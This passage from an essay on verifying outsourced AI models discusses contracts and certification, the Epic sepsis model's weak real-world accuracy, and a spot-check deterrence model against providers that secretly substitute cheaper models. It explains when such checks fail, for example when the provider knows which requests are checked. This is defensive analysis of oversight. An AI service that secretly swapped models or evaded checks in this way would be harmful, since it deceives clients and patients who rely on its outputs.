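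Wrong outputs can also lead to penalties. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for several failings, including faulty code that produced incorrect credit scores. In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises patients' records for hospitals, over its claim to make fewer than one severe error in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain to customers how it measures accuracy.

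The evidence for certification is also favourable, though weaker. HITRUST, which certifies the security of many American healthcare suppliers, reported that only 0.59% of the systems it had certified suffered a breach in 2024. But HITRUST sells the certificates, and it can count only breaches that the suppliers noticed and reported. Companies that pay for certification may also be more careful to begin with.

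The main weakness of contracts and certificates is that they depend on somebody noticing the failure. Criminals encrypted Advanced's systems, and TSB's customers couldn't get into their accounts, so neither failure could stay hidden. A slightly worse mammogram model or a copied image gives no such sign. Inspections don't make up for this. In 2024 the US health department's inspector general found that the department's HIPAA audits had covered only 8 of the law's 180 requirements.

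Hidden substitution has already happened in blood testing. Theranos, an American company, promised to test blood with its own new device but secretly ran most of the tests on other manufacturers' machines. It held a federal certificate at the time. Regulators revoked the certificate in 2016, after former employees and a newspaper exposed the company. By then, Theranos had withdrawn two years of results from its own device.

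Contracts and certificates therefore work well against failures that somebody is likely to notice, but less well against silent ones. Technical verification could detect some silent failures, but the client would still need the contract to get compensation.

### The sepsis model

Much harm comes from models that are wrong even when the provider runs them correctly. The best-known case is a model for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. Epic, which sells records software to hospitals, released the model in 2018. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

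In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It still raised alerts for 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Doctors most needed alerts for sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, but the model caught only 183 such cases.

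Researchers often summarise such results with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

If Epic had supplied a zero-knowledge proof with every score, all the proofs could have been valid, because nothing suggests that the hospital received the wrong model. Each of the 1,709 missed patients would have had proof that their low score was the correct output of the agreed computation. The signed records in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* have the same limit, since they certify the model and the input but not the quality of the decision.

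Epic could perhaps have proved its higher accuracy figure too. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A proof would have shown that the figure was calculated correctly, but not which definition of sepsis a hospital should use.

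Later research also found that a high score might reflect doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, because the model's inputs included whether they had ordered treatment. When researchers used only data from before any treatment or tests for sepsis, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. Most alerts were still false, and at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The model also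 couldn't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

Measured accuracy also depends on the method of scoring. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUROC for the second version of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction. A per-patient test can give the model credit for a single high score at some point in a long stay, while a nurse has to act on the current score.

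TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes an analysis of 22 studies of Epic's models. The analysis found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That objection is fair for the current version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

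The sepsis model is a good reason for a hospital with a limited budget to test a model on its own patients before paying for proofs. But the test results apply to later patients only if the hospital keeps getting the same model. The second version performs much better than the first, and the score at which the second version caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 between sites. A hospital that received the old model, or one tuned for another hospital, could get very different results from those in its test. If the hospital has tested a model, verification would keep the results useful by confirming that later predictions come from that model.

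### Deterring a provider that cuts costs

A client doesn't have to check every answer to discourage cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider saves $0.002 each time it answers with a cheaper model and loses $100 each time a client catches it. If the client checks a fraction q of requests, chosen at random, the expected loss per altered request is $100 × q. Cheating costs the provider more than it saves if

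$100 × q > $0.002, or q > 1/50,000

A provider might save $20,000 by altering ten million requests. If clients checked one request in 25,000, they would catch the provider 400 times, and it would lose $40,000. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the 400 checks would cost about $26.

The hypothetical saving is a realistic size. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, a clinical prediction cost up to 1.4 cents through OpenAI's service and up to 0.17 cents with an open-weight model on rented processors. But the result depends on several assumptions.

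First, the check has to be reliable. Let s be the saving and L the loss, and suppose the check catches an altered answer with probability d and wrongly accuses an honest provider with probability f. Cheating then fails to pay only if

q(d − f)L > s

A cryptographic proof has d close to 1 and f close to 0, which gives the original result. With a statistical test that catches only 10% of altered answers and never accuses honest providers, the client would have to check more than one request in 5,000. If rounding differences in honest answers trigger the test as often as cheating does, no amount of checking will deter cheating.

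The provider also mustn't know which requests the client will check, or it can answer only those honestly. Having the provider commit to all its answers before the client chooses would solve this, but the provider has to agree, and one that refuses may be the one that most needs checking. *Beyond Training* warns that the readiness it reports for its governance mechanisms assumes a cooperative company.

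The client must be able to collect the $100. A hospital can write the penalty into a contract and sue a company with assets, but an anonymous reseller might lose only a customer's remaining balance. If that balance is $1, the client has to check more than one request in 500. Deterrence by proof therefore relies on the contracts and courts that verification was meant to supplement.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the provider cheats only to save money on computation. Somebody who could gain $10,000 by changing one person's credit score wouldn't be deterred by a $100 penalty, even if they were certain to be caught. The bank would have to check that score before acting on it. Penalties also can't deter a fault that nobody knows about, although they may encourage the provider to look for faults.

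A small client would learn very little from such rare checks. A hospital that sends 15,000 mammograms a year and checks one in 25,000 would make one check every 20 months. That might remove a $30-a-year incentive to cheat, but a bad update could affect thousands of patients before the next check. To find such an update quickly, the hospital would have to check far more often than deterrence requires.

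### Why deterrence fails for privacy

None of this works for copied data, because checking a score never reveals copying. This makes d zero in the formula, so no rate of checking or size of penalty can make the left side greater than s.

Planted secrets raise d above zero, but only for thieves who use what they steal. A thief can also gain much more than a fraction of a cent, because a copied record may be worth something to a blackmailer or a rival company for years.

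Privacy therefore has to come from preventing access on every request. A hospital that checked the attestation report for only one upload in 50,000 would send the other 49,999 images without knowing who could read them.
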